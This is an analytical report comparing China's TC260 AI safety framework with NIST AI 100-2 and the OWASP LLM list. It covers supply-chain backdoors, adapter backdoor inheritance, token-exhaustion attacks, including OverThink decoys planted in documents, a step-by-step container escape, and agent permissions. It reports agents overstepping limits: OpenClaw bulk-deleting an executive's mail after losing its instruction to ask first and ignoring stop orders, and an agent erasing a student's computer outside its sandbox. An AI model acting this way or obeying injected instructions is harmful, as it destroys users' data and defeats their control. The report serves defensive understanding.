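OWASP's Supply Chain entry (LLM04:2026) covers the risk of acquiring a flawed component. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with the OWASP project, lists third-party models, training data, adapters and model files among these components. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves.

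Government security agencies use the term in much the same way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that pre-trained models and third-party datasets can bring an existing compromise into an organisation. NIST AI 100-2 is narrower and lists only model poisoning under supply-chain attacks (NISTAML.05) in its index, because NIST leaves tampered software to conventional security taxonomies.

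TC260 treats supply chain risk as the risk of losing supplies, both in clause 3.1.3(c) of version 1.0 and in clause 2.1.4(c) of version 3.0. In translation, the current clause says that individual countries use "unilateral coercive measures such as technology monopolies and export controls" to create barriers to development and "maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain", and that this brings "a prominent risk of losing supplies of chips, software, tools and services".

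The wording has become stronger since 2024. The official English of version 1.0 says certain countries "may" use such measures, but the new Chinese text has no equivalent of "may". TC260 has also replaced "technology barriers" with technology monopolies and added services to the things that could be cut off. It doesn't say which services, but hosted models are a likely candidate. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. However, the clause is about actions by countries, so on a strict reading it wouldn't cover these decisions by companies.

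### How a model file can run code

Developers save a trained model as a file so that others can load it. Many have used pickle, a standard tool in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and some of those instructions call functions. The file gives the function's name, then its inputs, then an instruction to run it.

Python may legitimately need to call a function named in the file to rebuild a table of weights. But an attacker can instead name the function that runs system commands and supply a command that downloads spyware. Python runs the command while loading the file, before the model is used.

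Business Today's *AI's Weakest Link* says that in February 2024 researchers reported about 100 models that ran code in this way on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. JFrog, the security company that found them, suspected that a researcher had uploaded at least one, so the count doesn't establish how many criminals were involved.

Scanning for dangerous function names helps, but attackers can get around it. In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face with files deliberately corrupted partway through. The site's scanner failed on the damaged files and didn't flag them. Python runs a file's instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before reaching the damage.

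A better defence is a file format that holds no executable code. A safetensors file contains a list of the model's tables and their sizes, followed by the numbers. Since January 2025, PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, has instead refused by default to call functions outside an approved list when loading a model file. Earlier versions offered the same restriction as an option, but researchers found a way around it (CVE-2025-32434).

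A safe file format doesn't make the model safe. The edit that made a model say Yuri Gagarin had been to the moon changed only numerical weights, so it would have survived conversion to safetensors. Mithril Security uploaded that model under an account name one letter away from that of EleutherAI, the original developer. LLM04:2026 covers this kind of impersonation, and Respan adds that a model's description page can't guarantee the origin it lists.

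NIST AI 100-2 classifies altered model weights as model poisoning. It has no identifier for a model file that steals a password while loading, because the model itself may still work as its developer intended.

### How one package reaches thousands of applications

Programmers rarely write an application from scratch. They download packages of ready-made code, which often depend on other packages. Business Today describes a typical AI system assembled from about 50 open-source projects. Those projects declare about 5,000 direct dependencies, and following the chain to its end brings in about 12,000 packages and 400 million lines of code.

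If each package had a 1-in-100,000 chance of being hijacked in a given year, a system with 50 packages would have a 0.05% chance of containing at least one hijacked package. With 12,000 packages, the chance would be about 11%. The rate is invented and real packages aren't equally attractive to attackers, but the comparison shows why choosing the 50 projects carefully isn't enough.

Automatic updates can add malicious code to a company's application without anyone there making a decision. Suppose the application is configured to accept any release of version 2 of some package. An attacker steals the maintainer's password and publishes version 2.7 with a backdoor. The next time the company's build server builds the application, it downloads 2.7 because that is the newest release.

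Attackers can sometimes compromise a software supply chain without a password. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* cites a 2022 dependency confusion attack on PyTorch's test releases. PyTorch kept one of the required packages on its own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, and the standard installation program gave priority to the public copy.

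In March 2026, attackers exploited the update process of LiteLLM, a gateway that lets an application send requests to many companies' models through one interface. According to Business Today, they compromised a dependency in the automated system that builds and tests the project's releases, then published a release with a backdoor. The backdoor stole cloud passwords, the keys administrators use to log in to servers, and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. A gateway is a good target because it often holds a company's keys to several model providers.

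Indusface's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025), a guide the security vendor has since updated, reports that the attack exposed more than 40,000 AI pipelines in 40 minutes. That rate of over 1,000 a minute suggests automated builds rather than people installing software by hand. The figure is imprecise because the guide doesn't specify whether exposed pipelines ran the malicious code or could only have downloaded it.

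The 40 minutes matter more to a defender because they affect the chance of downloading the backdoor. A server that rebuilt its application once a day, at a random time, and always took the newest release would have had about a 3% chance. With hourly rebuilds, the chance would have been 67%. Waiting a day before accepting any new release would have avoided the attack completely, but it would also delay urgent security fixes by a day.

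A compromised package can infect others automatically. The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 stole developers' passwords for a public store of JavaScript packages and used them to infect the developers' other packages. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says attackers began with a handful of widely used packages and have compromised up to 25,000 projects. That figure probably overstates the number of victims. Wiz, a security company that tracked the worm's second wave, counted more than 25,000 affected repositories but only about 350 affected users, because the worm created new repositories to publish what it stole.

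### Where the Framework covers bad components

The LiteLLM attack fits clause 2.1.4(b) of version 3.0 well. TC260 lists development frameworks, computing frameworks, execution platforms, software libraries, communication protocols, and the skills, plug-ins and service interfaces that agents call. Any of these may have defects, vulnerabilities or backdoors, or be badly configured or unreliable.

Clause 3.1.3(a) in version 1.0 of TC260's framework lists interfaces, feature libraries, toolkits and execution platforms, and covers flaws that attackers can exploit and backdoors planted deliberately. TC260 later added poor configuration and unreliability, which extended the clause to failures that involve no attacker.

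TC260 and OWASP mostly agree on component risks but group them differently. OWASP puts models and datasets in the same entry as software, while TC260 divides them between its model and data branches. A malicious pickle file fits neither branch well, because it contains a model but the danger arises when a framework loads it. Clause 2.1.4(b) fits best, since a framework that runs commands from an untrusted file while opening it has a defect.

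The clause also applies when a model becomes less reliable without anyone tampering with it or cutting off access, a problem that fits neither meaning of "supply chain" very well. For example, Business Today cites a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no published list of changes and no way for customers to return to the earlier version. A business that depended on those answers would have had an unreliable service interface, which clause 2.1.4(b) covers and NIST does not.

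### Flaws that pass from one model to another

Clause 3.2.1(e) of version 1.0 covers security flaws that pass from a foundation model to the models built on it. Adapters are a good illustration of how this happens. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer leaves a table of weights W untouched and trains two much smaller tables, B and A. The adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Adapters therefore take little compute to train and are easy to share.

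Suppose W contains a backdoor that responds to a trigger t. For that input, the adapted table gives

W′t = Wt + BAt

The term that carries the backdoor, Wt, remains unchanged. The second term, BAt, could cancel it only by luck. If a bank trains an adapter on customers' questions, none of the examples contain the trigger, so nothing in the training pushes BAt towards the value that would cancel Wt. A clean base model can also pick up a backdoor from a downloaded adapter.

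Repairs to a base model don't reach the models built on it as easily as flaws do. Business Today points out that an adapter needs the exact base weights it was trained on. If the base model's developer publishes a repaired version, the bank has to retrain and retest its adapter before switching, and may decide the old model works well enough. This adds to the problem in clause 2.1.1(b) of version 3.0, that nobody can repair every copy of an open model.

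OWASP's supply chain entry covers a base model or adapter that someone has tampered with. NIST's model poisoning category (NISTAML.051) also covers these, but only if an attacker caused the flaw. If a base model is easy to jailbreak because its developer did too little safety training, models built on it inherit that weakness. Only TC260's clause plainly includes this case.

### When software trusts what a model writes

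The software that receives a model's output can also have defects. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defined the problem as failing to check and clean output sufficiently before passing it to other components, and compared this to giving users indirect access to extra functions. The entry is now LLM10:2026.

An online shop might use a language model to summarise reviews and put each summary directly on its web page. A reviewer could then write a review that makes the model include a short program in its summary. Because the program arrives as part of the shop's page, a customer's browser runs it like the shop's own code, and it may be able to place orders in the customer's name. This is cross-site scripting, a web attack much older than language models. The shop can prevent it by encoding the summary, which means replacing characters such as "<" with codes that the browser displays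 as text instead of running.

The same mistake is worse in a command line, where one line of text can delete files or install software. *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, advises developers never to run a model's output automatically in a command line. For databases, it recommends parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately. These work when the model supplies only data, such as a surname. If the model writes the whole command, they won't stop it from deleting the customer table. The developer then has to limit the model to a set of approved queries or give it a read-only account.

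Improper output handling can cause failures even when there is no attacker and the model's answer is correct. For example, if a model correctly extracts the surname O'Brien from a letter, the name can break a badly written database query because the database may read the apostrophe as the end of the name. Respan reports that OWASP uses Misinformation for output that is wrong and Improper Output Handling for output that other software uses unsafely.

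The 2026 edition adds two routes, according to Invicti. One is a program that automatically fetches images or pages mentioned in the output, which is how the data left in EchoLeak. The other is a programmer's terminal that acts on hidden control codes in the text. These codes normally set colours or move the cursor, but an attacker could use them to overwrite a dangerous command on screen with a harmless one. Respan says the entry now also includes insecure code from coding assistants, which can carry the same defect into many products at once.

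NIST AI 100-2 has no category for this, and none of the lettered clauses on inherent risks or agents in Framework 3.0 describes it directly. Clause 2.2.1(c) covers contaminated responses, but these pass in the opposite direction, from the tool to the model. The closest match is an explanatory box in section 2.2.3, where TC260 warns that abnormal reasoning may turn directly into real operations when a model's constraints, isolation and monitoring are inadequate. That describes the danger of acting on unchecked output, but the box is about agents that attack computer systems, so it barely fits the example of the shop with the unsafe web page.

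| Framework provision | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP LLM list |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 3.1.3(a), and 3.0, 2.1.4(b): defective or backdoored components | No counterpart | Partial match: LLM04:2026 |
| 1.0, 3.1.3(c), and 3.0, 2.1.4(c): supplies cut off | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| 1.0, 3.2.1(e): flaws passed on by model reuse | Partial match: NISTAML.051 | Partial match: LLM04:2026 |
| 3.0, box in 2.2.3: abnormal reasoning turned into real operations | No counterpart | Partial match: LLM10:2026 |

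### Does an export ban belong in a list of AI risks?

Security specialists usually try to protect a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A hospital that can't replace its broken chips loses availability, whether the cause is a factory fire or US export restrictions, so supply disruption belongs on a list of security risks.

American writers, like TC260, use "supply chain" for something other than tampered code. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, names disruption, coercion and strategic dependency as growing threats to the security, reliability and availability of AI systems. Logistics Viewpoints' *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) describes defence planners asking how badly export controls, geopolitical tension or industrial bottlenecks could disrupt the AI systems they use. The article covers Anthropic's challenge to a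 Pentagon assessment that parts of the AI technology stack could present supply chain risks for government users.

One objection to the clause is that a trade policy isn't a vulnerability. Engineers can repair a faulty library, but they can't change trade law or detect export controls by scanning a model. Brackett warns that an overly broad definition of the AI supply chain makes it harder to set priorities, but also that a narrow one will miss real risks.

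The clause also has a political purpose. OhmyNews interprets the Framework as treating American technology controls as one of the dangers of AI. It reports that an appendix to version 3.0 lists respect for national sovereignty, and a right not to be forced to take sides, among the principles of trustworthy AI. China uses export controls too. In 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths that electronics manufacturers need, and under clause 4.1.2(f) of version 1.0, developers who supply models and algorithms abroad are to comply with export control requirements.

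The risk manager has the better argument about the event, but the engineer's complaint about the wording is fair. An engineer can't lift a ban, but she can test the effects of one by blocking the application's access to a supplier for an afternoon and seeing what stops working. She could use the same test to prepare for a supplier's bankruptcy or an earthquake at a chip factory, which the clause doesn't cover because it requires a country to act with malice. A clause on losing essential supplies for any reason would be more useful to her. It would also remove the accusation of malice, which may be why TC260 has not written it that way.

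### Inventories, signatures and second suppliers

Defending against bad components usually begins with knowing which components a system contains. SC Media reports that OWASP recommends a signed, up-to-date inventory of everything in an AI system, called an AI bill of materials. On the day of the LiteLLM attack, a company with an inventory could have checked within minutes whether it used the package, rather than having to search its systems while someone was possibly using its stolen keys.

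Infosecurity Magazine also recommends fixing the exact version of each component and blocking anything unsigned. A digital signature proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. An attacker who steals a project's signing key, or takes over a release process that signs files automatically, can publish a backdoored version with a valid signature.

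Tampering is also harder to detect in trained models than in some ordinary software. For such software, an inspector can rebuild the program from its published source code and compare the result with the distributed file. Any difference suggests tampering. According to Business Today, this check fails for trained models because two runs of the same training procedure on the same hardware produce different weights. The inspector therefore expects a mismatch even without tampering, and has to trust whoever vouches for the training.

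TC260's technical measures in version 1.0 are much closer to OWASP's than the framework's supply chain clause suggests. In 4.1.3(d), TC260 asks developers to consider the supply chain security of chips, software, tools, computing infrastructure and data sources, to track vulnerabilities in software and hardware, and to repair them promptly. Here "supply chain" plainly includes defective components. In 4.1.3(b), TC260 also asks for better detection of attacks on platforms that bring many models together, which could include sites like Hugging Face. Neither measure mentions inventories or signatures.

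Tracking vulnerabilities also depends on somebody publishing them. Brackett reports that the US National Vulnerability Database has a backlog and funding problems, and that these reduce the government's capacity to deal with risks to the AI supply chain. Public databases also do little to close the gap in testing that Wang described, because nobody could have listed a new backdoor like LiteLLM's before the attack.

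None of this would help a company that lost its supply of chips. It would need a second supplier, and the governance chapter of version 1.0 calls for more diverse sources of supply. But adding a supplier can increase the risk of receiving something compromised, even as it reduces the risk of being cut off. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance of cutting a company off this year and a 1% chance of delivering something compromised. With two independent suppliers, each able to meet the company's full needs, the chance of losing both falls to 0.01%, while the chance that at least one delivers something compromised rises to almost 2%.

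The first of those figures is also too optimistic if both suppliers are American, because one export rule could stop both on the same day. For models, a company can avoid this by keeping a copy of an open-weight model on its own machines. No government can cut off a copy the company already has, but the company then has to track new flaws and install fixes itself.

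## Attacks on computing infrastructure

A company that runs a model on its own machines has to protect the machines as well as the model. Attackers want to use the AI chips because they are expensive to rent, and the same machines hold model weights, training data and passwords. TC260 gave computing infrastructure its own clause in version 1.0 of the Framework and expanded it in version 3.0.

### What the clause covers

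The table compares the official English of clause 3.1.3(b) in version 1.0 with a translation of clause 2.1.4(a) in version 3.0.

| Part of the clause | Version 1.0, 3.1.3(b) | Version 3.0, 2.1.4(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure at risk | "diverse and ubiquitous computing nodes and various types of computing resources" | Chips, platforms that schedule computing jobs, and networks that link computing sites |
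| Causes | None given | Defects, vulnerabilities, backdoors and poor reliability |
| Results | None given | Altered models, stolen weights, hijacked training jobs and interrupted computation |
| Misuse of computing power | "malicious consumption of computing resources" | The same |
| Spread | "cross-boundary transmission of security threats" | Security problems that cross boundaries between computing resources of many origins and types |

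TC260 kept the descriptions of the threats of malicious consumption and cross-boundary spread almost word for word, and added the causes and results. Malicious consumption can mean wasting the owner's computing power or using it for the attacker's purposes.

The clause doesn't specify which boundaries it means. The Chinese text literally refers to boundaries between computing resources, such as two data centres that share work, but there is no good reason to exclude the boundary between two customers' programs on one server.

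### Inputs that make a model overwork

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through its weights. It stops when it produces an end token or reaches the operator's limit. If the end token had the same probability p at every step, the average answer would be 1/p tokens long, or 500 tokens for p = 0.002. An attacker who found a prompt that lowered p to 0.00001 would get 100,000 tokens on average, perhaps from a one-line request.

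In real models, p changes from step to step, but attackers can still aim to lower it. *Inducing Overthink* (2026), a paper on attacks against reasoning models, describes a 2024 method that searches for inputs using a loss that rewards delaying the end token. Other attacks make a model repeat itself or keep reconsidering its reasoning.

The research began with sponge examples, which Shumailov and colleagues published in 2021. An image classifier usually performs a fixed set of calculations, so the attacker targets chips that save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. A sponge example leaves fewer zeros to skip. If the share of zeros fell from 60% to 10%, the chip would perform 90 of every 100 multiplications instead of 40, or 2.25 times as many. Translation software is more exposed because its output can also get longer. *Inducing Overthink* reports increases of up to 6,000 times in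 real translation services.

Delay can be dangerous in itself. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that slow a self-driving car's response by making its software consider far more possible objects than usual, and others that drain the batteries of small devices.

For language models, Zhang and colleagues distinguish overthinking, in which the output is too long but still relevant, from unbounded drift, in which the model strays from the task and may never stop on its own. Overthinking is harder to detect because an overlong chain of reasoning looks much like careful work, whereas software can spot a model that repeats one sentence 500 times. Most of the published attacks require white-box access, so they are weaker evidence about commercial models whose weights are secret.

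*OverThink* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker puts a decoy problem, such as a long planning puzzle, in a web page or document that the model will read. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights or even an account with the application. The model works on the decoy and then answers the user's question correctly. On three sets of test questions, the attack multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by 13, 46 and 12. The highest figure came from SQuAD, whose questions can be answered from a short passage, so it probably partly reflects how little reasoning those questions normally need. For coding agents, decoys in code and instruction files multiplied the number by up to 17.

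Because the answer is correct, the user has little reason to complain. As with other indirect injections, banning abusive users doesn't help.

### Who pays for the extra tokens

At $10 per million output tokens, a request that triggers 100,000 tokens costs the operator $1, so 10,000 such requests cost $10,000. Ordinary 500-token answers to 10,000 requests would cost $50. A limit on the number of requests applies equally to both cases because it doesn't account for the number of tokens generated.

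An attacker who pays for his own tokens bears most of the harm himself, so the attack makes sense when someone else pays, as with a free chatbot, a flat-rate monthly subscription, a stolen access key, or a decoy triggered by other people's requests.

Limiting each answer to 2,000 tokens would reduce the $10,000 to $200, but it would also cut short the answers honest users need for hard problems. If the whole application has a spending cap of $500 a day, an attacker can use it up with only 500 requests, and every customer then loses the service until the next day. Separate budgets for each customer prevent this unless the attacker opens hundreds of accounts.

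Tokens may account for only part of the cost. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can trigger dozens or hundreds of operations, including queries to outside services and new cloud workloads. A failed step may run repeatedly. Cohen added that this can exhaust a budget whether an attacker caused the problem or the agent got stuck in a loop.

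### Lost service and lost money

NIST AI 100-2 lists energy-latency attacks (NISTAML.014) under availability breakdown, its category for loss of access, and says they require only the ability to send queries. The index lists this identifier only under predictive AI, although the text mentions language processing. The diagram for generative AI has a label for "increased computation", but the index has no matching entry. For an attack on a chatbot, the closest identifier is therefore NISTAML.018 if the attacker types the prompt, or NISTAML.017 if the attacker plants it in a document. NISTAML.017 covers injected prompts that make a model do a time-consuming task before it answers.

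If the operator pays the $10,000 and the service stays fast, nobody has lost access, so NIST's definition doesn't fit. OWASP's Unbounded Consumption (LLM06:2026) fits because it covers unsustainable costs as well as outages. It also covers copying a model through many queries, which has little to do with costs or outages.

OWASP moved the entry from tenth place to sixth. Invicti reports that the new edition shifts the emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry, where an attacker can cheaply trigger computation that is expensive for someone else. Reasoning models, images and connected tools raise the cost of a single request. Infosecurity Magazine reports OWASP's reason slightly differently, as the resources and costs required to tackle the problem. The incident data disagreed sharply with the vote on two other entries but not on this one, so the rise probably reflects practitioners'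 votes more than a surge in recorded attacks.

Cost is a reasonable basis for the change. *Chatter Attack* (2026), another paper on these attacks, cites earlier work which found that, after several hundred million queries, running a model has cost more than training it. OWASP now recommends spending caps, token-based cost controls, and circuit breakers that stop an agent when it exceeds a set limit.

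TC260's "malicious consumption" covers the $10,000 bill whether or not the service slows down. But "malicious" excludes Cohen's agent in a loop, which OWASP includes, and an operator may not know whether there was an attacker. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disruption after the launch of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to heavy traffic and an underestimate of how much computing power its reasoning would need. DeepSeek itself blamed large-scale malicious attacks when it restricted new registrations, and both explanations could be true.

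Clause 2.2.1(c) also lists "resource overload" among the risks of the tools that agents call, and it does not require malice. It would cover the loop if the agent overloaded a tool, but not if the agent only increased the bill for tokens.

### ShadowRay 2.0: a cluster that runs anyone's program

An attacker who takes over computing infrastructure can use it for their own work. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a computing job over a cluster of machines. A developer sends Ray a program, and Ray runs it on whichever machines are free. By default, Ray didn't check who sent the program, so anyone who could reach the cluster over the internet could run code on it.

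The public vulnerability record, CVE-2023-48022, lists this flaw as disputed. Anyscale, which develops Ray, argues that the report is irrelevant because its documentation includes an instruction to run Ray only inside a strictly controlled network. Anyscale describes the design fairly, but many users did not follow the instruction.

Lumelsky and Elbaz's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025), written for Oligo Security, reported in November 2025 that attackers were exploiting the flaw to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Oligo had seen attackers use it in 2024 as well. According to FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025), the malware submits jobs through exposed Ray dashboards, which lets it spread from cluster to cluster without anyone directing each step. The attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, steal data and flood other people's servers with traffic.

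eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes Oligo's count of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first discovery. An exposed server is not necessarily a hijacked one, so the figure doesn't measure the number of victims. It does suggest that publicity about the flaw did not stop people from putting Ray on the open internet.

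Hijacking is expensive even without data theft. If an accelerator (a chip specialised for AI work) costs $2 an hour to rent, an intruder who uses a cluster of 64 for a 60-hour weekend takes $7,680 worth of computing. The intruder may also be able to copy any weights or passwords that the cluster's jobs can read.

The Ray case falls under two of the Framework's clauses. Clause 2.1.4(a) covers malicious consumption of computing resources and hijacked training jobs but doesn't list poor configuration as a cause, whereas 2.1.4(b), on components, does. If one accepts Anyscale's view that Ray works as designed, 2.1.4(b) describes the cause better and 2.1.4(a) describes the harm.

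### Escaping from a container on a shared server

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one server, because an idle accelerator still costs money. They may put each program in a container, which packages it with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the machine. The containers share the core of the server's operating system. A program that breaks out of its container may be able to reach the other customers' programs.

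In July 2025, the chip maker NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in its Container Toolkit that allowed this. The toolkit connects a container to the server's accelerators, and part of it runs with high privileges outside the container. According to the official record, CVE-2025-23266, the flaw is in the steps that prepare a container to start and could let an attacker run code with elevated permissions. The possible results include data tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

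Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found the flaw and showed how the escape works:

1. The attacker prepares a container that includes a malicious software library and a setting that tells Linux to load this library before any other.
2. The cloud company starts the container, and the privileged part of the toolkit picks up the attacker's setting.
3. The toolkit loads the malicious library, which now runs on the server with the toolkit's privileges.

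The attacker can then read or alter other customers' data and models on that server. Wiz built the container with only three lines of instructions. Wiz demonstrated the attack but did not report that criminals had used it, so the case is strong evidence that the boundary could fail but does not show how often it has failed.

Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. The danger varies greatly among them, because a company that runs only its own trusted containers does not share its machines with potential attackers. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed the flaw. Wiz also advises cloud companies to supplement containers with a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, which gives each customer a separate operating system. This uses some extra computing power, but an attacker who escapes from a container must still get past the second barrier.

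The escape fits the Framework's cross-boundary threat well if that threat includes crossing the boundary between customers. The escape could also lead to the altered models and stolen weights listed in 2.1.4(a).

### Should an AI framework cover the machines?

| Problem under 3.0, 2.1.4(a) | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP LLM list |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that waste computing power | Partial match: NISTAML.014, .017 and .018 | Partial match: LLM06:2026 |
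| Hijacked clusters | No counterpart | Partial match: LLM04:2026, for the flawed component |
| Escapes from containers | No counterpart | Partial match: LLM04:2026, for the flawed component |
| Computation interrupted by unreliable hardware | No counterpart | No counterpart |

NIST AI 100-2 covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. This excludes the container escape, which would work just as well if the neighbouring customer were using the accelerator to render a film instead of for machine learning. General cybersecurity standards already deal with such flaws.

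The limit is harder to apply to attacks on hardware that target a model. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that bits in a neighbouring row change. NIST AI 100-2 lists it as a way to extract a neural network. Zhang and colleagues describe BitHydra, an attack that flips bits in a model's weights so that the model takes more computation to run. Its method belongs to hardware security, but it changes the weights, as model poisoning does, and has the effect of an energy-latency attack.

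OWASP writes for people who build applications on language models. Many of them rent the model from another company and have no access to the cluster it runs on, so they couldn't fix Ray or NVIDIA's toolkit themselves. With only ten entries, it is sensible for the list to leave out most attacks on computing infrastructure.

TC260 counts defects in any component of an AI system, including the machines it runs on, as inherent risks. This duplicates ordinary cybersecurity, but it suits a regulator because a company that has tested only its model can't claim to have covered all of AI's inherent risks. The clause is too general to be much use to an engineer, since it doesn't cover how to isolate one customer from another or who may submit a job.

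China also has a more specific standard, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing Platforms* (GB/T 45958-2025), which clause 2.1.4(a) doesn't mention. According to Digital Policy Alert, TC260 issued it on 1 August 2025 and it took effect on 1 February 2026. The prefix GB/T marks a recommended national standard, not a compulsory one.

In the technical measures of version 1.0, TC260 asks operators to build and run computing platforms safely, with the aim of uninterrupted operation and service (4.1.3(c)). This goal addresses outages better than waste, because an operator whose chatbot stayed online throughout the $10,000 attack would meet it but still need a limit on spending per user.

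## AI agents and their permissions

An AI agent plans a series of steps and carries them out through tools, such as those that send e-mails or move money. An operator can limit how much each user of a chatbot spends, but with an agent it also has to limit what the model does. Version 3.0 of the Framework has four clauses and an appendix on agents, OWASP publishes a separate top ten for them, and NIST AI 100-2 covers them in less than a page.

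### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs ordinary software to carry out actions. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, for example the payment tool, an account number and an amount. The software makes the payment and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next step. This continues until the model writes that it has finished.

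If a chatbot gives someone a wrong account number, that person may notice before paying, but an agent makes the payment itself. The law firm Han Kun similarly says of robots that a chatbot's wrong instruction may only need correcting, but can injure someone or lose money if an agent controls a mechanical arm, a door lock or a payment account.

Errors are also more likely in longer tasks. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake only 67% of the time.

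Science and Technology Daily describes a case from February 2026. A company executive connected an agent called OpenClaw to a personal mailbox and told it to ask before deleting or archiving anything. During the long task, the software compressed the earlier part of the model's input, and the instruction disappeared. The agent started deleting e-mails in bulk. Several orders to stop had no immediate effect, so the executive had to turn off the computer.

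China Youth Daily reports another case, which Tsinghua University professor Xu Ke described at a conference in October. His student asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky programs. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and erased all the data. The case doesn't establish the newspaper's conclusion that agents can break through isolation, because the agent may have had access to the whole computer from the start. If so, only the student's instruction limited the agent to the sandbox, much like the executive's request to ask first.

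### An assistant that reads mail and pays bills

Suppose a design studio with $40,000 in the bank uses an AI agent to read its mail and pay its bills. At first the owner gives the agent her own logins, so it can read, send and delete any e-mail, and pay any amount to any account.

Later she gives it a login of its own, with narrower permissions:

- It can read the invoices folder but can't send or delete e-mails.
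- It can pay twelve suppliers, using account numbers that only she can change.
- It can pay up to $500 per bill and $2,000 per week. Any other payment waits for her approval.

The mail server and the bank enforce these limits, so nothing the model writes can change them.

| What goes wrong | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's e-mail contains an instruction to pay $9,000 to a new account | The assistant pays | The payment waits for approval |
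| The assistant reads $390.00 as $39,000 | It spends nearly the whole balance | The payment waits for approval |
| It loses the instruction to ask before deleting | It may delete the whole mailbox | It can't delete anything |
| A hidden instruction tells it to forward the studio's contracts | The contracts leak | It can't open the contracts or send e-mails |
| It reads $390 as $490 | It overpays by $100 | It overpays by $100 |
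| A listed supplier bills $450 for work it never did | The assistant pays | The assistant pays |
| It overlooks the electricity bill | The bill goes unpaid | The bill goes unpaid |

Narrow permissions prevent the largest losses, whether from an attack or a mistake, but they don't stop harmful actions that look just like permitted ones. The bank can check the size and recipient of a payment, but not whether the supplier did the work. The weekly limit slows losses but doesn't cap the total. If nobody checked the statements, a dishonest supplier could collect $104,000 in a year, more than the studio had when it started.

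A small leak is also still possible, because a listed supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice that makes the assistant copy a competitor's prices into the reference text of the next payment to that supplier.

Because the assistant has a separate login, the bank's records distinguish its payments from the owner's, and she can cancel its access from her phone without locking herself out. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, an article about a NIST blog post of 27 August 2026, lists shared logins among the main problems with early agents and adds that an agent may find credentials left unsecured and use them to extend its access. With broad permissions, the studio's assistant could find a password in an old e-mail.

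Asking the owner to approve more actions would help only up to a point. NIST warns, according to @IT, that people who see constant requests start approving them by reflex. The owner will probably read two requests a day carefully, but not 200. NIST describes an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" of permitted actions in advance and the system stops the agent if it leaves the plan. The studio's payment limits work similarly.

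The studio's first arrangement was excessive in all three ways listed in OWASP's Excessive Agency entry (LLM03:2026). The assistant could delete e-mails (functionality), read the whole mailbox (permissions) and pay strangers without approval (autonomy), none of which it needed to do. The 2025 edition covered damaging actions regardless of what caused the model to go wrong, so the entry applies to both the stranger's e-mail and the misread invoice.

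### The four clauses and Appendix 2

TC260 lists the risks of agents in section 2.2.1 of Framework 3.0:

- **(a) Identity and permissions.** Poor management can lead to hijacked credentials, impersonation and excessive authorisation. The agent may then use tools beyond its authority, carry out sensitive operations or reach resources without permission.
- **(b) Reasoning and planning.** An agent may misunderstand what the user wants, stray from the task or have its goal hijacked. The causes include limits in its design, changes in its environment and malicious interference.
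- **(c) Tool calls.** Attackers may hijack or poison tools or contaminate their responses, and tools may be overloaded.
- **(d) Memory.** An agent may keep information it shouldn't, remember it wrongly, or have its memory polluted or stolen.

Clause (a) covers the studio's broad permissions, and clause (b) fits the misread invoice reasonably well. The executive's lost instruction fits either (d) as a distorted memory or (b) as a departure from the task. None of the clauses directly covers the autonomy part of Excessive Agency. An agent can have exactly the permissions its job requires and still be dangerous because nobody checks its largest payments.

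Appendix 2, the "Agentic AI risk management framework", deals with that problem. It takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with about half a page for the four clauses. 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, lists the stages at which version 3.0 addresses agents' risks: design, deployment, the input of instructions, planning, tool calls, memory, output and deactivation. OhmyNews describes four requirements in the appendix but links only the last, on retirement, to a stage. The stages given below for the other three are inferred from when a company could apply them.

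During design and deployment, each agent gets a unique identity and only the permissions its task requires, a rule called least privilege. The studio's owner did both when she created the second login.

A person approves high-risk operations, most naturally at the tool call, because that is the last moment before the agent's output has an effect. A person who approved only the plan "pay this month's invoices" wouldn't see that a payment was for the wrong amount.

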